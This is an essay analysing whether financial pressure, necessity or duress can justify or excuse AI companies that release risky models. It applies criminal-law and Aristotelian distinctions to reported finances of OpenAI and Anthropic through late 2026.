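# Financial pressure, necessity and duress as excuses for AI firms that impose risk

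## How does excusing an agent differ from justifying an act?

In law and moral philosophy, someone accused of wrongdoing has two main ways to defend themselves without denying the act. A justification claims that the act was right, or at least permissible, in the circumstances. An excuse concedes that the act was wrong but claims that the agent should not be blamed for it, or not fully. Criminal lawyers have debated the distinction mostly in cases of killings, prison escapes and crimes committed at gunpoint, but it also applies to companies that build advanced AI systems. These firms say that investors, the price of compute (the chips, data centres and electricity used to train and run AI models) and the need to survive limit how cautious they can be. A firm could offer that statement as a justification or an excuse, and its wording alone does not show which it is.

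Suppose a firm believes that its next model carries a small chance of catastrophe, meaning harm on the scale of mass death or worse. The firm also expects to run out of money if it delays release by a year, so it releases the model now. This is risk imposition, which means exposing other people to a chance of harm, whether or not the harm occurs. The firm might offer a justification, such as "releasing is best for the world", or an excuse, such as "we had no real choice".

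### A driver at a red light

The same distinctions apply in a much smaller case, such as a driver who runs a red light and hits nobody. Any wrong the driver has done consists in the risk to people who might have been crossing. To apply the distinctions, we need to know why the driver did it.

A driver who says "My passenger was bleeding badly and the hospital was two minutes away" is offering a justification. The driver claims to have weighed a small danger to strangers against a large danger to the passenger and chosen correctly. Because this claim is about the act, it depends on facts such as how clear the crossing was, how fast the passenger was losing blood, and whether an ambulance was already close.

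A driver who says "A man in the back seat put a gun to my head and told me to drive" is offering an excuse, and need not claim that driving was a good idea. Perhaps the gunman was fleeing a robbery and the public would have been better off had the car stopped. The driver's point is that nobody could fairly expect a person in that seat to refuse. In *Justification as Excuse Plus*, Edwards (2025) explains excuses in terms of fault, arguing that agents have an excuse when their reasoning met the expectations that others reasonably have of a responsible person, even if there were decisive reasons against what they did.

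Suppose the passenger had only a shallow cut, and the driver panicked at the sight of blood without checking the wound properly. A court might well reject the defence, but most people would still blame this driver less than one who ran the light for fun. The panic is a mitigating factor, which lowers blame or penalty without removing responsibility. In *Justification, Excuse, and Mitigation in Criminal Law*, John Gardner observes that criminal law heavily regulates the list of defences but leaves the list of mitigating factors almost open. Gardner adds that the distinction between the two is less sharp outside court, because ordinary guilt, unlike a conviction, comes in degrees.

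A driver who says "I was late for work" fully explains why the car crossed the line, but gives no reason to think the crossing was right or the driver less to blame. Every justification and every excuse includes an explanation, so an explanation alone can be mistaken for a defence. Similarly, a firm that says its investors would not fund a slower schedule has only explained its schedule. To defend itself, it also has to argue that the release was right, or that no one could fairly have expected it to act otherwise.

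Gardner treats the denial of responsibility as a further, separate answer, as when a new medicine leaves a person with no idea what he is doing. Edwards also distinguishes this from an excuse and calls it an exemption. The difference matters to Gardner because people want others to judge them as reasonable beings, and they give that up when they plead incapacity. An AI firm has the same motive to avoid the plea, since the firm asks the public to trust its judgement about a dangerous technology.

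### Where necessity and duress belong

Two criminal defences, necessity and duress, apply to most of these cases. Necessity covers breaking the law to avoid a greater harm, and duress covers acting under another person's serious threat. The bleeding passenger seems to be a case of necessity and the gunman a case of duress, but these examples don't show that necessity always justifies or that duress always excuses.

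Writers disagree about whether duress and necessity are justifications or excuses because each defence can rest on a comparison of harms, a claim about pressure, or both. George Fletcher's encyclopedia entry *Excuse* reports an argument that duress is a justification, because giving in is the lesser evil if the threatened harm is much worse than the crime. Fletcher treats the view that threats merely excuse as more common. Necessity can also be either. The companion entry *Justification* gives the example of a person who takes a neighbour's car without permission because it is the fastest way to get a sick child to hospital, where breaking the law does more good than harm. A person who steals to avoid starving may instead plead that hunger left too little freedom to choose. Fletcher calls this "personal necessity" and counts it as an excuse. German law puts it in the same provision as duress,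 while English and American courts, according to Fletcher, have resisted it.

Canadian courts have gone furthest in treating necessity as an excuse. In *Perka v The Queen* (1984), Justice Dickson wrote for the majority of the Supreme Court of Canada that necessity excuses an act when the person had no other reasonable choice. Dickson did not want judges to weigh the benefits of breaking a law against the benefits of obeying it, because that would mean second-guessing the legislature. In *R v Ryan* (2013), the Court grouped duress with necessity as an excuse and held that the act remains wrong.

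In *Necessity as a Justification*, Donald Galloway thinks the Perka ruling leads to fictions. In Dickson's example, a freezing climber breaks into a mountain cabin, compelled by "normal human instincts". Galloway changes the example so that the climber is safe and breaks in to get help for someone else. If instinct compelled this climber, praise is inappropriate, but if the climber chose freely, the ruling offers no defence. Galloway thinks we decline to condemn the rescuer because we value the disposition to rescue, which is a matter of justification. He notes that Dickson's judgment itself appears to call a good Samaritan justified in speeding an accident victim to hospital, contrary to its general conclusion.

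That Samaritan closely resembles the driver with the bleeding passenger, yet a Canadian driver in that position must still argue that he was compelled to act. In a Nova Scotia case, a man named Pleau had driven while impaired to take a companion with a gashed head to hospital. He pleaded necessity, and the judge cited Perka's statement that the defence covers acts that are "normatively 'involuntary'". The name of a legal defence therefore does not reliably show which moral claim is being made. An AI firm that pleads "necessity" might mean that release was the better course, or that it had no real choice.

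### What turns on the label

A criminal court acquits on either ground, so the practical differences lie mostly outside the verdict. One difference is in how the law treats people who resist or help the agent. Fletcher holds that a person may use force in self-defence against an excused attacker, such as an insane one, but not against a justified one, such as a police officer making a valid arrest. Joshua Dressler's textbook section *Justification versus Excuse* compares two people who each supply a gun. Someone who supplies it for justified self-defence has assisted a lawful act and commits no crime. A sane person who supplies it to an insane killer may be guilty of murder, because the killer's excuse is personal and does not cover the supplier.

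If an AI firm's release of a model is justified because it really is best for the world, the cloud company that hosts the model is helping with something right, and a regulator who knows the facts has no good reason to block it. If the firm merely has an excuse, the release is still wrong. Regulators may block it, employees may refuse to work on it, and the cloud company needs its own defence, because pressure on the firm does not excuse its supplier.

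Excuses and justifications also differ in whether they carry over to later cases. A justification applies to anyone who acts in the same circumstances for the same reasons, while an excuse leaves the prohibition unchanged. Fletcher gives the example of a defendant whom a court excuses because he didn't know the law. If he leaves the courthouse and does the same thing again, he is plainly guilty. Fletcher adds that when someone breaks the law expecting to be excused, the expectation is itself an argument against excusing them, because it is hard to reconcile with the idea that the act was involuntary.

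Legislators can permit an act in advance. English traffic regulations of 2002, quoted in *Craggy v Chief Constable of Cleveland Police*, let fire, ambulance and police vehicles treat a red light as a signal to give way when stopping would be likely to hinder their work. The crew must still not cross in a way or at a time likely to endanger anyone. Drivers can rely on the rule on every call without showing that the pressure of the moment was too much to bear.

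Whether an agent owes an apology or compensation depends less clearly on whether the act was excused or justified. An agent who offers an excuse concedes that the act was wrong, and so should apologise even if they are not to blame. Fletcher recounts that under the old common law, a man who killed in a sudden brawl after retreating as far as he could was excused from execution but forfeited his property, whereas a man who killed under the statutory justification of self-defence kept his. But forfeiture is a penalty, so it is little guide to what an excused agent owes victims. A justified agent may also owe compensation. Most people would think that the parent who took the neighbour's car should at least replace the petrol and pay for any dent.

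The most awkward difference for an AI firm is timing, because excuses are normally assessed after the act. In Fletcher's scheme, justifications come from norms addressed to the public, who may act on them, while excuses come from norms addressed to judges and juries, who decide afterwards whether to hold someone accountable. A driver forced at gunpoint to run red lights has an excuse for those he runs while the gunman is in the car, but not for any he runs after the gunman gets out. The prison cases have a similar limit, since the escapee with the strongest defence is the one who flees a threatened attack and means to surrender as soon as he is safe.

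A justification, like an excuse, lapses when the reason for it ends, as when the passenger has reached the hospital. Until then, an agent with a justification may carry on with a clear conscience, whereas an agent with only an excuse is doing wrong the whole time and ought to be looking for a way to stop. The firm in the test case wants to keep its model running for months and then, presumably, to build another. An excuse like that of the gunman's victim would not permit this, and the firm needs something closer to the fire brigade's standing permission.

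### Doubts about the line

The drafters of the Model Penal Code, a model criminal statute for American legislatures, doubted that they could draw sensible lines between justifications and excuses. Dressler reports that they also thought the added complexity would outweigh the benefits. Greenawalt's *Distinguishing Justifications from Excuses* (1986) concluded that the law should not attempt comprehensive and precise distinctions between the two.

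Greenawalt had earlier attacked the tests that lawyers use to sort the cases, and Hurd (1999), in *Justification and Excuse, Wrongdoing and Culpability*, sets out his counterexamples in order to answer them:

- By one test, an act is justified only if others may not rightly stop it. But a woman may reasonably take the man circling her house for a killer and shoot at him, when he is in fact there to read the meter. He may surely shoot back.
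- Another test is that nobody has a right against a justified act. Yet an innocent suspect has a right not to be arrested, and the officer with a valid warrant is justified in arresting her.
- A third asks whether we would recommend the act to others, which Greenawalt takes to assume that justifications are general and excuses personal. Duress fits badly, because most American jurisdictions ask whether "a person of reasonable firmness" would have given in, which is a general standard.

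Greenawalt settles for a looser distinction, in which an act is justified if the agent had good reason at the time to think it warranted, and excused if it was unwarranted but the agent is not to blame for it.

Hurd replies that the formula conflates whether an act was wrong with whether the actor was culpable. To believe reasonably that a shooting is justified, a person needs evidence of some fact about when shooting is wrong, and that fact cannot depend on the shooter's beliefs. The woman who shot at the meter-reader did wrong without being culpable, so she has an excuse, and his right to shoot back is no longer puzzling. Horowitz (1986), in *Justification and Excuse in the Program of the Criminal Law*, also answered Greenawalt, arguing that justification and excuse play distinct roles in criminal law and should not be blurred.

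Hurd's argument shows that there are two questions, but not that courts can sort every case, and the prison escape is a good reason for doubt. Greenawalt thinks that the prisoner fleeing an attack and the guard who stops him may both be justified. Fletcher thinks the guard is justified and the prisoner at most excused. Hurd thinks the prisoner who truly means to surrender does right and the guard does wrong blamelessly, but she allows that a guard's role might make it right to stop even a rightful escape. A regulator facing an AI firm is in something like the guard's position, because it cannot see the firm's intentions and its job may be to stop certain kinds of release whatever the firm intends. The essay *Unjustified* says that no scholar is close to producing practical agreement on the concepts or on how to classify the defences, which seems fair for the escape cases.

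These disputes matter less for the AI firm than one might expect, because "releasing is best for the world" and "we had no real choice" are different claims whichever theory is correct. The disputes arise mostly where a reasonable person is mistaken or where two people with good reasons come into conflict. The first case could include a firm that reasonably but wrongly believes release is best for the world. Greenawalt would call that release justified, and Hurd would call it at most excused. Even on Hurd's view, the excuse would come from the firm's reasonable mistake about the world, not from its shortage of money.

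### The evidence for each claim

To support the claim that releasing the model is best for the world, the firm would have to show how large the chance of catastrophe is, how much another year of work would reduce it, what people would gain from having the model sooner, and what competitors would do in the meantime. The firm's bank balance matters only if it can show that its own survival makes the world safer. A firm with ample cash could make the rest of the argument just as well.

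To assess a firm's excuse that it had no real choice, we need to examine its cash and debts, the terms investors offered, and the options the board turned down. We also need to judge whether anyone could fairly expect the people in charge to let the company fail. The model's usefulness to its customers is irrelevant to this excuse.

A defendant may plead both justification and excuse, but the evidence for one can damage the other. If a board spent months calculating that release was the better course, it does not look as though it had no choice. And if the board also says it would have waited if it could, it comes close to admitting that waiting was better.

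A firm that acted only to save itself also cannot always justify its act by pointing to a good result. Edwards describes a surgeon who operates on a patient's eyes, wrongly believing that the patient has not consented. On what Edwards calls the simple view, the consent justifies the operation whether or not the surgeon knew of it. Edwards explores a stricter view, which Gardner later adopted, on which an agent has a justification only if there was an undefeated reason for the act and the agent would have had an excuse had that reason been missing. The surgeon fails this test because no responsible doctor operates without believing that the patient agreed. A firm that released a model to meet its payroll, without trying to find out whether release was safe enough, would also fail it, even if the release turned out to be best for everyone.

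## What financial pressure do AI firms say they are under?

An AI firm that pleads it had no real choice has to say what pressure it was under. The public record is fullest for OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. In blog posts, interviews, court testimony and share filings, both have said that they need enormous sums of money. Most of these statements only explain what the company did, or justify it by the good the company expects to do with the money, and hardly any is an excuse as it stands.

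A firm that says it must raise money or keep up with its rivals could be worried about any of four things:

- insolvency, which means that it cannot pay its debts as they fall due, or that its debts exceed its assets
- being unable to fund its next model, even though it can pay its existing bills
- losing market position as customers move to a competitor
- a lower valuation, so that investors pay less for each share

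Any of these can lead to another, but only insolvency directly threatens the company's existence. A firm whose valuation halves still has the same cash, staff and models.

### OpenAI's changes of structure

Sam Altman, Greg Brockman, Elon Musk and others founded OpenAI in 2015 as a non-profit laboratory that promised to work "unconstrained by a need to generate financial return". Much of what we know about its early finances comes from a post that OpenAI (2024) published on 27 December 2024, when its board was arguing for a new structure. By that account, the laboratory raised $137 million in cash donations, less than a third of it from Musk, and received credits and discounts for cloud computing. It had no products or revenue. Its researchers at first thought progress would depend more on good ideas than on supercomputers, but later concluded that the most advanced systems would keep needing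 more compute.

In 2019 OpenAI estimated that it would have to raise about $10 billion to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), which it defines as a highly autonomous system that outperforms humans at most economically valuable work. It did not expect donors to give that much, so it set up a for-profit unit controlled by the non-profit. It capped the profits that investors and employees could take, with anything above the cap going to the non-profit. The unit raised over $100 million, then another $1 billion from Microsoft. By 2020, the board wrote, OpenAI could raise more only by showing that its technology could earn revenue, so it built its first product. The board added that the product taught the company how safety in the real world differs from safety in the laboratory, which is a reason to favor the release apart from raising money.

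In a December 2024 post, OpenAI's board said why the company had to replace its 2019 structure. "We once again need to raise more capital than we'd imagined," it wrote, and investors at this scale needed conventional equity, meaning ordinary shares with no cap on profits. The board planned to turn the for-profit unit into a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company legally required to balance shareholders' interests with a stated public purpose. The new company would run and control OpenAI's business. The non-profit would hold shares in it and do charitable work in areas such as health care and education.

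The board justified the new structure by arguing that OpenAI's work on AGI would benefit humanity and that the structure would help it succeed. The word "need" makes this sound like an excuse, but OpenAI needed the capital to build AGI, a goal it could have chosen not to pursue. To offer an excuse, the board would have had to argue that nobody could fairly expect OpenAI to scale back that goal, but it did not.

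Critics objected to OpenAI's proposed corporate structure because it would remove rules that let the company put caution ahead of profit. In April 2025 a group of legal and AI experts, non-profit representatives and former OpenAI employees made this case in *Not for Private Gain* (2025), an open letter to the attorneys general of California and Delaware. The safeguards they feared losing included the profit cap, the non-profit's ownership of any AGI, and the directors' duty to the public, which the attorneys general could enforce. They complained that Altman had praised such safeguards to Congress in 2023 and that OpenAI had never adequately explained why the safeguards had become obstacles by 2024.

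The critics' most damaging objection was to the goal itself. OpenAI's legal purpose is to ensure that AGI benefits humanity, and under its Charter, its statement of principles, the mission is also fulfilled if OpenAI's work helps others achieve this. The Charter also commits OpenAI to stop competing with, and start assisting, a safety-conscious project that comes close to AGI first. OpenAI's mission could therefore succeed even if it ran short of capital and failed to build AGI. The critics also argued that no amount of money would serve the mission better than control of a leading AI company. OpenAI could reply that it has more influence over safety while it is at the frontier, and its Charter does say that advocacy alone would be insufficient, but this is again an argument about what is best for the world.

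On 5 May 2025, after discussions with the two attorneys general, OpenAI (2025) changed its plan and announced that the non-profit would keep control of the new public benefit corporation. In a letter to employees, Altman wrote that making the company's services broadly available would take hundreds of billions of dollars and might eventually take trillions. OpenAI would still remove the profit cap, which Altman said made sense when one company seemed likely to dominate AGI, but not in a world with many strong competitors.

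Investors accepted the compromise. Altman said that it worked "well enough for investors that they're happy to continue to fund us", according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI to File Scaled-Back Restructuring That Keeps Nonprofit in Charge*. He also said that the Japanese investor SoftBank had reaffirmed its commitment of up to $30 billion, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI restructures as public benefit corporation under non-profit control* (2025). The December plan would have given investors ordinary shares and ended the non-profit's control. The critics' letter cited reports that recent investments depended on lifting the profit cap, so investors may have insisted on ordinary shares. But OpenAI kept raising money without ending non-profit control, which weakens any claim that financial pressure forced it to adopt the original plan.

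OpenAI completed the change on 28 October 2025. According to OpenAI's *Our structure*, the non-profit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, received 26% of the company, worth about $130 billion, and the right to more shares if the price rises more than tenfold after 15 years. Microsoft held roughly 27%, and employees and other investors held the rest. OpenAI said it made the change to raise capital and attract the talent needed for its mission. The Foundation appoints all the company's directors and can replace them at any time, so other shareholders cannot vote out a board for being too cautious. They can still decline to invest more, which may or may not amount to a threat.

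### The Musk trial

Musk, who had given OpenAI $38 million in its early years, sued the company for abandoning its charitable purpose. The case went to trial in Oakland, California, in April and May 2026, and OpenAI's leaders had to testify about how much money they had needed and when.

Brockman, OpenAI's president, said that its computing costs had grown from about $30 million in 2017 to an expected $50 billion in 2026 (The Standard, *OpenAI projects US$50 billion spending on computing power this year*, 2026). According to The Mendocino Voice, Altman testified that Musk had stopped donating $5 million a quarter after failing to get his way, which left OpenAI very little time before its money ran out. A year of those donations, $20 million, would have covered about two thirds of the 2017 computing costs. Altman said that he and Brockman had raised about $50 million from charitable donors,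 but that they thought the mission would take hundreds of millions and then billions.

Altman also argued in testimony that becoming a for-profit was the only way to raise enough money to develop safe and powerful AI, according to Axios' *Altman and Musk put AI trust on trial* (2026). He meant the only way to reach OpenAI's goal, though the phrase sounds like an excuse. The board made the same kind of argument in its December 2024 post.

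As a defendant, Altman had reason to stress the shortage of money, but Musk's conduct supports him on this point. Musk left OpenAI in 2018 after failing to persuade its other leaders either to merge it with his car company, Tesla, or to create a for-profit entity that he would lead, according to Fox Business' *Federal jury delivers verdict on Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI*. Both men seem to have thought that donations would not be enough, and they disagreed at least partly about who would be in charge.

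The court never decided whether OpenAI had to become a for-profit. On 18 May a nine-person jury found, after about two hours, that Musk had missed the three-year deadline for suing. It did not rule on the merits (Goldman, 2026, *Jury rules against Elon Musk in $150 billion lawsuit against OpenAI*). The jury was advisory, but Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers accepted its verdict and dismissed the claims (OPB, 2026, *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk*). Musk said he would appeal.

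### Amodei on economic survival

Anthropic's founders left OpenAI partly because they thought it gave safety too little attention. In February 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that the company was under "an incredible amount of commercial pressure" and made things harder for itself by doing more safety work than other companies. "The pressure to survive economically, while also keeping our values, is just incredible," he said.

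Anthropic was not short of money at the time. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reports in *Anthropic was supposed to be a ‘safe’ alternative to OpenAI* that it had announced a $30 billion investment the week before, at a valuation of $380 billion. Its run-rate revenue, which is recent revenue scaled up to a full year, was $14 billion and had grown tenfold in each of the past three years. The investment equaled more than two years of revenue at that rate.

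Amodei added that Anthropic was trying to sustain its tenfold growth, so by "survive" he probably meant keeping pace with competitors. He had earlier said that if Anthropic sat on the sidelines, "we're just going to lose and stop existing as a company". That remark conflates two of the four pressures, losing to competitors and going out of business, because a company can lose to a rival and carry on for decades as a smaller business.

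These remarks are best read as explanations rather than excuses, because Amodei was not defending a particular release and was claiming credit for doing safety work despite the pressure. If Anthropic later cited the same pressure to account for a risk it would otherwise have avoided, it would be offering an excuse, and it would have to show that it needed such rapid growth to survive. A company that has grown tenfold in a year can usually grow much more slowly and still pay its bills, unless it has already promised to spend money it has yet to earn.

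### Anthropic's share prospectus

Anthropic had made such promises by October 2026. On 26 October it published its prospectus, the document a company must file before selling shares to the public. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*, found at least $475 billion of commitments to cloud providers, and as much as $750 billion including leases of computing chips. An amended filing a week later put the total at about $895.4 billion, nearly all for compute and infrastructure. Anthropic will spend this over about two decades, according to Rijo (2026) in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*.

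Anthropic's customers have not made comparable commitments. About 80% of its revenue in the first half of 2026 came from businesses that pay by usage, and many contracts let them cut back or leave with little or no notice. Anthropic wrote that "we must grow our customer base and expand revenue rapidly" to meet its commitments. It also told investors that it expected its growth to slow.

Anthropic's best argument that falling behind could eventually destroy it rests on its contracts, some of which require minimum payments whatever the demand. Suppose a rival releases a better model and many customers switch. Anthropic's revenue would fall, but it would still owe these payments. *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks* (Mills, 2026) reports, citing the prospectus, that missing certain payments could trigger defaults on other agreements, bring forward the repayment of debts and put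 Anthropic's access to computing at risk. Losing market position could therefore lead to insolvency. However, Anthropic signed these contracts itself, and a defence based on pressure may fail if the firm created the pressure.

The argument also depends on how close the danger is, and in October Anthropic was not close to running out of cash. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, calculates that the company had raised $141 billion and still had $131 billion of it, and that its cash flow in the first half of the year was positive by $3.9 billion. In the same six months it spent $2.4 billion on serving customers and $9.7 billion on computing and infrastructure for developing future models. Anthropic could cut the spending on future models if it ran short of cash, though it would then be more likely to fall behind and lose customers.

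Although Anthropic needs to grow, it also warned investors in its prospectus that AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" and that its models' abilities might advance faster than its safety measures. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, adds that, according to the filing, the entire insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophic accident. Amodei puts the chance that AI destroys humanity at between 10% and 25%. In the amended filing, Anthropic said that it might "imminently" reach what its safety framework describes as dramatically accelerated progress attributable to AI.

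Companies disclose risks in a prospectus because investors are entitled to know what could cost them money. The disclosures do not give a company a defence against anyone else, since shareholders cannot accept a risk of catastrophe on behalf of the public. After publishing its disclosures, Anthropic also could not plausibly say that it did not know its products might be dangerous.

On Mowshowitz's reading of the filing, Anthropic claims that it will lose to its rivals unless it achieves recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help to build better AI systems, and that it will not slow down unless the rest of the industry does too. This comes closer to an excuse because the company identifies an especially risky activity and says what it would lose by abstaining, though the loss would be to its market position.

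Anthropic is also a public benefit corporation, so it could not say that the law obliges it to put profit first. Its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes a duty to balance stockholders' financial interests against the interests of those its conduct materially affects and the responsible development of AI. A trust whose members have no financial stake elects most of the board, and the founders control 50.1% of the votes on most other matters. Experts quoted in ABC News' *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (2026) think this leaves the company wide leeway in judging whether it benefits society. That leeway would let it accept lower profits for the sake of caution, but it would also let it be less cautious to make more money.

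### OpenAI in December 2026

OpenAI's finances looked worse by the end of 2026, though most of the figures come from leaks because the company is private. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI’s revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating after GPT-6.2’s disappointing debut*, reports that its annualised revenue was about $50 billion at the end of November, the same as two months earlier and around 20% below its internal target. Landymore (2026), in *OpenAI’s Revenue Is Flattening Out Right When It Desperately Needs Growth*, explains that this measure combines income from active subscriptions with a projection of how much customers will use OpenAI's products over a year.

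OpenAI expected to spend $45 billion more cash than it took in during 2026, about 80% above its earlier forecast, and another $40 billion in 2027. *OpenAI expects $45bn cash burn, says ‘enterprise run rate doubled’* (Dina, 2026) reports that the company was struggling to close a $20 billion funding round, which it had already scaled back, and that borrowing was expensive because it had no credit rating from the major agencies. *OpenAI expects to burn US$ 45 billion in cash in 2026* (Radar Digital, 2026) puts the company's compute commitments at $750 billion through 2030.

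The table compares the two firms. The OpenAI figures come from Dina, Forlini and Radar Digital, and the Anthropic figures from Rijo and Mowshowitz.

| | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue, July to September 2026 | $10 billion | $17.0 billion |
| Operating loss, July to September 2026 | about $13.5 billion | $567 million |
| Funds held | $130 billion (December) | $131 billion (October, before its share sale) |
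| Compute commitments | $750 billion through 2030 | $895.4 billion over about two decades |

Anthropic's total commitments are larger, but OpenAI has much less time to pay. Anthropic's commitments average about $45 billion a year, and its revenue from July to September was equivalent to $68 billion a year. OpenAI's commitments average more than $150 billion a year, and it forecasts revenue of about $105 billion in 2027. Neither company is likely to pay in equal instalments, so these averages are only a rough guide to the burden.

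OpenAI did not claim hardship in public. It told Forlini that it was "rapidly growing" into an "increasingly diversified business". It was still seeking investment and planned to go public in 2027, so it had good reason to sound confident. An AI firm that wants to use financial pressure as an excuse will often have to persuade investors that it is thriving while persuading everyone else that it had no choice.

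### Which pressures have the firms faced?

OpenAI faces a real prospect of a lower valuation. It was seeking funds at a valuation of $1.25 trillion, and Dina reports that two investors thought it might have to go public for less. The direct cost would be small for a $20 billion round, since OpenAI would sell 1.6% of itself at $1.25 trillion and 3.2% at half that valuation. The cost grows with the amount raised, and OpenAI needs a lot. But it falls mainly on existing owners, so it seems a very poor excuse for exposing the public to danger.

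Anthropic listed in November at about $1.5 trillion. Reports of its share price in early December conflict. Dina puts the company slightly below its listing value, while Forlini puts the shares 45% above the listing price. Even if the price had fallen, Anthropic had already collected the money from the sale.

Both firms have faced pressure over market position. OpenAI has lost business customers' spending to Anthropic, and early testers of its latest model, GPT-6.2, were disappointed. Anthropic struggled against OpenAI and others in the third quarter, according to Mowshowitz. Its revenue still grew by 47% that quarter. The lead has changed hands quickly enough for both companies to worry, and this is the pressure that Amodei's remarks describe most accurately.

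OpenAI has most consistently described the pressure it faces as an inability to fund its next model. It gave this reason for creating its for-profit unit in 2019 and for its plan of December 2024. The evidence was strong in 2019, because the company estimated that it needed $10 billion and had raised less than $140 million in cash donations. The evidence is weaker for December 2026, because OpenAI has $130 billion on its balance sheet and can presumably pay for its next model. It is less clear whether it can pay for the data centres and models it has planned for the rest of the decade. In a July presentation, the company projected that it would spend $278 billion more than it took in from 2026 to 2030, roughly twice what it now holds. Anthropic raised money easily throughout 2026, but it ran short of computing capacity in the third quarter, so it spent $5 billion on compute at short notice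 and at higher prices.

Neither firm appears close to insolvency. Their commitments to buy computing fall due in future years, and both companies hold enough to cover their expected losses for some time. Forlini's source did not say how much of OpenAI's $130 billion is cash, but if most of it is, it would cover about three years of losses at the rate forecast for 2027. Either company could become insolvent later if its revenue stopped growing while its payments kept growing.

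On the available evidence, the closest either firm has come to running out of money was OpenAI's cash crisis after Musk stopped his donations, and we know about that mainly from Altman's own account. OpenAI had no products then, and its research included game-playing software and robotics, so it was exposing the public to very little risk when it was most likely to run out of money.

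## Why does pressure ever excuse anyone?

An AI firm that could prove it was about to run out of money would still have to explain why anyone should blame it less for what it did next. People lie, steal and cut corners under financial pressure every day, and most of them have no excuse. Philosophers disagree about which pressures excuse wrongdoing and why, and much of the disagreement goes back to a few paragraphs by Aristotle.

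### Aristotle's mixed actions

Aristotle begins Book III of the *Nicomachean Ethics* by observing that people praise or blame voluntary acts, and pardon or even pity involuntary ones. An act is plainly compulsory when its cause lies outside the agent, who contributes nothing to it, as when a whirlwind carries a man off. Two other examples in Standard Ebooks' *Book III*, a translation by F. H. Peters, are harder to classify. In one, a tyrant holds a man's parents or children and will kill them unless he does something disgraceful. In the other, a ship is in a storm and its captain throws the cargo overboard. (Aristotle mentions no captain, and says only that "any sensible person" would do it to save himself and the crew.)

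Aristotle calls it a mixed act when a captain throws cargo overboard in a storm. Nobody throws away property for its own sake, but in the storm the captain chooses to do it. He moves his own limbs, and he could have left the cargo where it was. Aristotle therefore thinks that mixed acts are more like voluntary acts than involuntary ones. Peters translates him as saying that people desire or choose these acts at the time, while Crisp, in *Book III*, uses "worthy of choice", which comes close to saying that the captain was right.

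Because the agent chose the act, others can judge it, and Aristotle thinks their judgment should depend on what was at stake. They praise someone who endures disgrace or pain for a great and noble result, and blame someone who does so for a trifling one. They pardon someone who does wrong under pressure "too strong for human nature". But he thinks a person should suffer the most painful death rather than do certain things. He gives the example of Alcmaeon, who claims in a play by Euripides that he had to kill his mother. Aristotle finds Alcmaeon's reasons absurd. Thomas Hobbes would have been more lenient, because he held that no law can oblige people to give up their own survival.

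The captain and the firm in the test case both do something regrettable in an emergency, but the captain gives up property to save lives. The firm releases a risky model because it would otherwise run out of money, so it would put lives at risk to save property. It is more like a captain who keeps a valuable cargo on board because losing it would ruin him, and hopes that the ship stays afloat. A small chance of sinking makes his choice less bad, but it is still the reverse of the one Aristotle describes. The tyrant's victim is no better a model for the firm, because he is trying to save his family's lives.

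In *R. v. Perka, Nelson, Hines and Johnson* (1984), a case on necessity, the Supreme Court of Canada cited this part of Aristotle. The case involved a real captain who unloaded his cargo in bad weather. His ship was carrying marijuana from Colombia to Alaska when it developed mechanical trouble, made for the Canadian coast and ran aground. Fearing that it would capsize, he ordered the crew to unload the drugs, and prosecutors charged the smugglers with importing them. The Court ordered a new trial because even a captain in a storm must consider whether he has a reasonable legal alternative, and the trial judge had not dealt with that question.

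Aristotle also discusses people who say that something pleasant or noble compelled them, since it too lay outside them. He replies that every act would then be compulsory, because everyone acts for such ends. He thinks it absurd to blame the attraction rather than one's own readiness to yield to it. This reply applies to some of the pressures on AI firms. A founder who says the firm could not pass up a higher valuation is describing an attraction, whereas one who cannot pay the staff next month has something to fear.

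Aristotle says little about why unbearable pressure should earn a pardon. Modern writers have tried to explain why, and their explanations give different reasons for accepting or rejecting the firm's excuse.

### Was the act truly voluntary?

Canadian judges excuse people who act under duress or necessity on the ground that the act was not truly voluntary. In *Ryan*, the Supreme Court of Canada repeated the principle that only conduct that is "the product of a free will and controlled body" should attract criminal liability. Someone who obeys a gunman still controls their body, so the Court calls the act *morally* involuntary, meaning the person had no realistic choice and no legal way out. The Court accepts that the person may still deserve some moral blame, and treats the excuse as a concession to human frailty.

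The case for excusing someone under pressure is most persuasive when they have only seconds to decide. A driver with a gun at his head hardly chooses to obey, and punishing him would do little to make the next driver refuse.

*Excuse, justification and collapse* cites the philosopher John Hyman, who points out that a person under duress can often choose to resist, even if it is dangerous. Some people under duress are calm, and it would be odd to deny an excuse to a mother whose family is in danger merely because her training helps her control her fear. Overwhelming desires also do not always excuse. Most people might find it impossible not to steal if they had the ring of Gyges, which makes its wearer invisible in Plato's story, but we would still call them thieves.

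In *Emotions and the Veil of Voluntarism*, Berger objects that the Canadian account is merely descriptive. A judge can say that an emotion constrained someone's will without asking whether the emotion was a good one to act on. Greed can constrain a person as much as fear, so a court that excuses only the frightened person must be relying on some further judgment.

*Ryan* also suggests that involuntariness isn't the whole explanation. Nicole Ryan's husband had repeatedly threatened to kill her and their daughter, and she agreed to pay an undercover police officer $25,000 to kill him. The Nova Scotia Court of Appeal upheld her acquittal because it held that duress protects people whose conduct is morally involuntary, whoever the victim is. The Supreme Court held that she could not rely on duress because her husband had not made his threats to force her to commit the crime, though it stopped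 the prosecution because a second trial would have been unfair. The Court limited duress in this way partly to keep it separate from self-defence, but the purpose of the threats did not affect how free Ryan was to choose.

An AI firm would struggle to show that a release was involuntary in this sense, because a board typically takes advice, considers several options and votes rather than acting on instinct. The firm would also need to show that it had no legal way out, and bankruptcy is one. Bankruptcy may be a disaster for everyone who built the company, but courts have procedures for it, and a company can go through it without releasing anything.

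### A fair opportunity to do otherwise

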